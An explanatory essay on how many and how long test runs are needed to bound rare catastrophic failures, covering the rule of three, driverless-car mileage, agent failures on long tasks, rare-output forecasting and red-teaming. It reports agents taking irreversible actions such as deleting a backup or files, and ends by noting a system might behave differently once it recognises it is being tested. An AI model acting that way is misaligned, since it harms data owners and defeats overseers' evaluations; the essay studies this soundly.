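Neither GPT-5.4 nor Claude Opus 4.6 went broke in its five KellyBench runs, but that is weak evidence that their risk of bankruptcy is low. A model with a 45% chance of going broke in each run would still have a 5% chance of avoiding bankruptcy in five independent runs. An evaluator who wants to rule out smaller risks needs more runs.

### The rule of three

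Suppose every exposure carries the same hazard h, and the exposures are independent. The chance of n exposures without ruin is then (1 − h)^n. The largest hazard that a clean record leaves reasonably possible is the one at which this chance falls to 5%. For small h, ln(1 − h) is close to −h, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so

h ≈ 3/n

If the hazard were larger than 3/n, fewer than 5% of tests would come out clean, so a clean test limits the hazard to 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the limit is 4.6/n. 95% confidence here is different from a 95% probability that the hazard is below 3/n, which would also depend on what the evaluator believed before the test.

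A thousand clean runs limit the plausible hazard to about 0.3% per run. If the developer then runs the system a million times, the test result is compatible with up to about 3,000 disasters. The delivery robot would need 299 clean trips through the crowd to rule out a hazard of 1% per trip.

Even a test as long as the deployment is too short to be reassuring. After 1,000 clean exposures, a hazard of 0.3% per exposure is still possible, and it would cause ruin within the next 1,000 exposures 95% of the time. To limit that risk to 5%, the test needs about 58 times as many clean exposures as the deployment will have. An evaluator who initially considered every hazard from 0 to 1 equally likely would be less pessimistic, but would still see only an even chance of another 1,000 clean exposures.

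If one exposure in the test ends in ruin, the 95% limit rises to about 4.7/n, and after two it is 6.3/n.

### 270 million miles without a driver

Road deaths show how demanding the rule is when the event is rare. In 2013, the US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated that a fleet of driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, from test driving alone, that its own rate was no higher. With 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour day and night, that would take 12.5 years.

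Stronger claims need many more miles. A count of x deaths typically varies by about √x by chance, so estimating the death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that many deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles.

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than people's, if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
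| The rate to within 20%, if it equals people's | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate below people's, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

The figure in the last row is for a test with an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If the cars were only 5% safer than human drivers, detecting a difference in deaths would take 215 billion miles.

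In September 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo published an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles in five US metropolitan areas, almost exactly the distance in the table's first cell. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, regardless of fault, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. According to its safety page, that is 55 fewer crashes, which implies about 3 instead of 58. Luck is very unlikely to explain such a large gap. Allowing for chance in Waymo's count, the reduction is still at least 86%, provided the human benchmark is right.

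The evidence about deaths is much weaker. At the 2013 rate, human driving would have led to about three deaths over this distance. Even if Waymo's crashes had caused none, the 95% upper limit on its death rate would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, just above the human rate. One death would raise the limit to about 1.75. Cars that avoid most serious crashes probably avoid most fatal ones too, but that conclusion relies on assumptions about how crashes happen, because there are too few deaths to test it directly.

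A smaller sample can be enough to compare rates of more common events. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of roughly 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, or about 64 crashes compared with 203 over the full distance. Average drivers would be expected to have only about 0.5 deaths over that distance, too few to show whether Waymo's death rate is lower.

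Splitting a large sample can also produce subsets too small to learn much from. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes the company's figures for Atlanta, where typical drivers would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries and Waymo had none. A fleet as dangerous as those drivers would have had a 30% chance of having no such crashes.

The mileage is evidence only about similar driving. An earlier version of Waymo's safety page says its human benchmarks are for surface streets, so we can infer little about motorways from the comparison. According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Software updates can also change how a car drives, which makes older miles less relevant.

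The miles are also not independent exposures to every danger. Kalra and Paddock mention cyberattacks, which could affect many cars at once. If every car runs the same faulty update, a thousand cars on the road provide one test of that update, much as 50 fund managers who insure against the same crash provide one test of their strategy.

### When short runs can replace long ones

If the hazard is constant, only the total number of steps matters, so a thousand runs of 10 steps provide as much evidence as 10 runs of 1,000 steps. The shorter runs finish sooner if they run in parallel.

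Short runs can miss a hazard that grows over time. Suppose an agent manages a company's records and leaves small errors uncorrected, so that its risk of ruin is one in a million on the first step, two in a million on the second, and so on. In 1,000 runs of 10 steps, there is a 95% chance that no run ends in ruin. An evaluator who applied the rule of three to those 10,000 clean steps would conclude that a 1,000-step deployment had at most a 26% risk of ruin. The true risk is 39%, and over 3,000 steps it is 99%. Had the evaluator planned 10 runs of 1,000 steps instead, the chance of seeing at least one ruin would have been over 99%.

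Debt can make the error even larger. A company that starts with $1,000 and loses $10 a day runs out of money on day 100. If its first 90 days are simulated a million times, it survives every run, which gives 90 million days without a bankruptcy. The rule of three would then put the upper bound on the daily hazard at 1 in 30 million, although bankruptcy is certain ten days later.

When the hazard decreases during a run, short runs exaggerate the danger of a long deployment. For example, machines with faulty parts may break soon after starting up, while machines that survive the first day work for years. The evaluator may then reject a good system, but won't mistake a dangerous one for a safe one.

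Some dangers appear only after a particular event. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, describes research on agents that summarise their own history when it becomes too long. The summary may leave out safety rules from the start of the task because those rules have not yet come up. An evaluation will miss this problem if every run ends before the first summary, no matter how many runs it includes.

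### How agents fail as tasks lengthen

The simplest model of a long task assumes that every step has the same independent chance of a fatal error, like the robot's trips through the crowd. Chen and colleagues consider this a useful baseline that research has not confirmed. They cite the original Vending-Bench study, in which capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that derailed and rarely recovered. The survey found no general theory that predicts when a run will derail.

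The choice of hazard model matters when evaluators extrapolate from a popular measure of progress, the length of task that an agent completes half the time. If that length is 10 hours and the hazard is constant, the agent would complete 99% of tasks that take about 9 minutes. If the hazard instead grew in proportion to the time elapsed, the agent would complete 99% of tasks that take about 72 minutes. A growing hazard would also make tasks longer than 10 hours much riskier than the constant model predicts.

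In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks by adding necessary steps or combining several tasks into one, to see what changed. They defined a task's length as the fewest actions an ideal agent would need, so repeating a failed command 50 times did not make a task longer. They collected more than 3,100 runs from agents that used GPT-5 variants and Claude models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots.

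As tasks grew longer, planning and memory errors became the main causes of failure. In one database example, an agent deleted the backup before it had finished moving the data, which left no way to recover. Short tasks may have too few steps that depend on earlier ones for such mistakes to matter. Wang and colleagues call the study a pilot. They used a language model to label the causes of failure and checked its labels against human experts' labels on only 40 runs.

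Rahman and colleagues labelled individual steps in agents' runs. In software tasks, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer-use tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Errors cluster, so the steps of one run are not independent opportunities for error.

Clustering of errors alone would not make the hazard rise for long. If a step's chance of being wrong depended only on the previous step, the share of wrong steps in software tasks would settle at about 5% after the first few steps. Other results suggest that the effects of a mistake last longer. Fresh mistakes made up 58% of errors in the first third of a run but 39% in the last third, and the rest followed from earlier mistakes.

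About 43% of the failed runs had no single turning point, because the failure built up gradually. An evaluator who looks only for one disastrous action will miss how these runs went wrong. The final step looked correct in 84.1% of failed software and computer-use runs, so checking only that step would often miss the failure too.

Most failed tasks do no lasting damage, so these failure rates do not measure how often ruin occurs. Rahman and colleagues' safety audit comes closer. It flagged 65 unsafe actions, three quarters of them irreversible. Many came late in long runs, when the agent was short of space and deleted files to keep going, a kind of danger that a large set of short tests would miss.

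### Choosing the length and number of runs

These results suggest a procedure for deciding how long an evaluation should run. For example, an owner might plan to use each delivery robot for 1,000 trips and want to know whether the direct route is worth the risk.

1. Estimate the exposure in deployment. Here it is 1,000 trips per robot, and an owner with 50 robots should also plan for 50,000 trips in total.
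2. Calculate the hazard that would reverse the ranking. With a constant hazard, the direct route earns more over 1,000 trips only if its hazard is below about 1 in 4,200. If an accident could injure people, the acceptable hazard is lower.
3. Estimate how long slow failures need. The owner should list whatever can build up, such as wear, debts, uncorrected errors or vandals' knowledge of the route.
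4. Make each run long enough for those failures to happen, and as long as the deployment if possible. If vandals need 400 trips to learn the route, a 400-trip run ends just as the danger begins.
5. Use the rule of three to set the number of runs. Ruling out a hazard of 1 in 4,200 takes about 12,500 clean trips, or 13 runs of 1,000 trips.

With full-length runs, the evaluator can treat each run as a single exposure, without assuming anything about how the hazard changes during it. Thirteen clean runs limit the chance of losing a robot within 1,000 trips to about 21%. But if all the losses came at the start, the safe route would earn more once the direct route lost more than one robot in nine. It takes 26 clean runs to rule out a loss rate that high.

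A test that allows no failures will reject many good policies. A robot with half the critical hazard would have only about a 22% chance of completing 12,500 trips without being destroyed. Allowing one loss makes the test fairer but lengthens it to about 19,800 trips. The evaluator should choose the length and the number of permitted losses beforehand, because someone who keeps extending a failed test until the record looks good will eventually approve some dangerous policies.

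This procedure is for rewards that add up. If they compound, the evaluator should compare growth rates or median results instead.

### Extrapolating from the tail

When enough runs would be too expensive, runs without a failure can still show how close the system came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure the probability that a question will elicit a harmful answer, even if the model's first answer was harmless. One question might elicit dangerous instructions once in a million attempts, and another once in ten thousand. The highest of these probabilities tend to rise predictably as the set of questions grows.

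Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 questions each have at least a 10^−6 probability of eliciting a harmful answer, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 each have at least a 10^−4 probability. Ignoring its minus sign, the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, when the questions are ten times rarer. If the pattern continues, it shrinks to about 2.7 for the riskiest 1 in 10,000 and 1.8 for the riskiest 1 in 100,000. The evaluator would then expect the worst of 100,000 questions to elicit a harmful answer about 1.7% of the time, without testing that many.

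Jones and colleagues fit this relationship to the ten highest probabilities in the test. In experiments on dangerous chemical and biological information, they used 900 questions to forecast the highest probability among 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their settings for this task, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the questions.

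The forecast assumes that users will ask the same kinds of questions as the testers, and ten data points can easily mislead. The method is also harder to apply to agents. Jones and colleagues could calculate many of their probabilities directly from the model, but to measure how often a year-long business simulation ends in bankruptcy, testers have to run the whole simulation many times.

Because small risks add up over many questions, Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer across a whole deployment.

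### Searching for failures

Testers can look for situations that are likely to cause a failure instead of waiting for one to occur by chance. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) did this in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* with a simulated driver and a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. The humanoid fell about once in 110,000 random episodes, so testers could run tens of thousands of random episodes without seeing a fall.

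Uesato and colleagues trained a program to predict which starting conditions were dangerous, using failures from earlier versions of each agent, which had failed more often during training. They then tested the finished agent on the conditions with the highest predicted risk. For the median humanoid, this method found a fall after 33 episodes, about 3,100 times faster than random testing. For the median driver, it found a crash 198 times faster than random testing.

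A failure found this way does not show how common failures are, because the tester chose difficult conditions on purpose. Importance sampling corrects for that by giving less weight to conditions that the test includes too often. Suppose football crowds fill the square on 1% of days, but a tester makes half of 1,000 trips on those days. Each loss on a match day counts as 0.02 of a loss, and each loss on an ordinary day counts as 1.98. If the tester loses 10 robots to the crowd on match days and none on ordinary days, the estimated overall hazard per trip is 10 × 0.02 / 1,000, or 1 in 5,000.

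Even after the 500 clean trips on ordinary days, the hazard on those days could be as high as 0.6%, 30 times the overall estimate. Importance sampling gives the right answer on average, but one test can badly underestimate a danger that the tester didn't think to look for. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit: their method is not enough if the finished agent's failures are unrelated to those of its earlier versions.

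Evaluators of language models now use related methods, such as automated red-teaming, in which one model writes prompts designed to make another misbehave. Jones and colleagues generated their questions this way and found that their forecasts could help testers decide which attacking models to give more computing time. They also cite Wu and Hilton (2024) on estimating the probability of rare outputs.

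### Measuring severity separately

Testers also need to know how bad the failures are. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability improved much less than accuracy over 24 months of releases.

Their safety measures record how often an agent breaks a rule and, separately, how severe the violations are, with 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. The two can be multiplied into one risk figure, but then an agent that commits minor violations on 20% of tasks gets the same result, 0.05, as one that commits severe violations on 5%. On this scale, deleting a company's only database also counts as at most four times as bad as a minor violation, so an evaluator who cares about ruin should count irreversible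 harm separately.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. Their consistency measure would give such an agent a high score. It equals (2p − 1)² for an agent that succeeds with probability p, so the robot on the direct route, which succeeds on 99% of trips, scores 0.96 out of 1.

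### What to report beside reward

Every evaluation in which ruin is possible should report the number of ruined runs and the exposure alongside the average reward. The figures below are typical results for a 20-trip test with 50 robots on each route.

| | Direct route | Safe route |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 1,622 | 1,600 |
| Robots lost | 9 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Trips completed or attempted | 910 | 1,000 |
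| Estimated hazard per trip | 1.0% | 0% |
| 95% upper limit on the hazard | 1.7% | 0.3% |

A buyer who saw only the first row would choose the direct route. With the other rows, the buyer can calculate the crossover horizon and compare it with the planned length of the deployment.

A survival curve shows when ruin happens by plotting the share of runs that have avoided it up to each step. A steady hazard makes the curve fall by the same percentage in each period. If that percentage grows over time, extrapolating from short runs is unreliable.

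Counting runs that were stopped early as survivors can overstate the survival rate. Suppose 20 runs begin, one is ruined at step 40, and the evaluator stops ten others at step 50. One of the remaining nine is ruined at step 80. Two ruins in 20 runs suggest 90% survival, but only nine runs were still running at step 80. The standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, multiplies the survival rates at the two steps, 19/20 and 8/9, and gives 84%.

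Counting ruins also requires a reliable way to detect them. A simple keyword search missed 77% of the unsafe actions in Rahman and colleagues' audit. The best of six language models found the first mistake in only 27% of failed software runs and 32% of failed computer-use runs. Comparing the database before and after each run, as Khurdi did, avoids relying on keyword searches or language models.

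### Objections to longer tests

Long tests take a lot of resources, but fairly safe systems use much of them because dangerous systems usually fail early. At a hazard of 1% per trip, half of all robots are lost within 69 trips, so the owner can abandon the direct route long before the planned 12,500. Evaluators can also start with quick searches for failures and save full-length runs for the systems that pass.

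A regulator who demanded conclusive proof before allowing any driverless cars could also cause deaths through delay. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, about 25 more people would die over every 11 billion miles that humans drove instead. This is a good argument for accepting weaker evidence when the existing alternative is also dangerous, but it is much less persuasive when people already do the task safely.

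Some hazards are too small for any test to measure. US aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, as Rabanser and colleagues note. Under the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take three billion hours without such an error, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers also need other evidence, including simulations, tests of particular scenarios and pilot studies. Some uncertainty will remain even then, and they conclude that regulators should plan to revise their rules as they learn.

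When testing can't show that ruin is rare enough, developers can limit the damage with backups, spending limits and human approval for irreversible actions. They can also expand use gradually, because after n clean exposures, the 95% upper limit allows for about three disasters in the next n exposures but about 27 in the next 9n. Gradual expansion makes sense for accidents that society can survive and learn from, but not for a catastrophe that must never happen.

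Some harms should not be tested on real people or infrastructure. Evaluators can instead use simulators and isolated copies of software, and can count near misses in live use. But a clean result in a simulator puts an upper bound on the hazard only for the dangers the simulator includes.

The rule of three assumes that a system behaves the same way in testing as in deployment. If the system can tell the two apart and acts differently, more tests without a failure may provide little evidence about its hazard in deployment.
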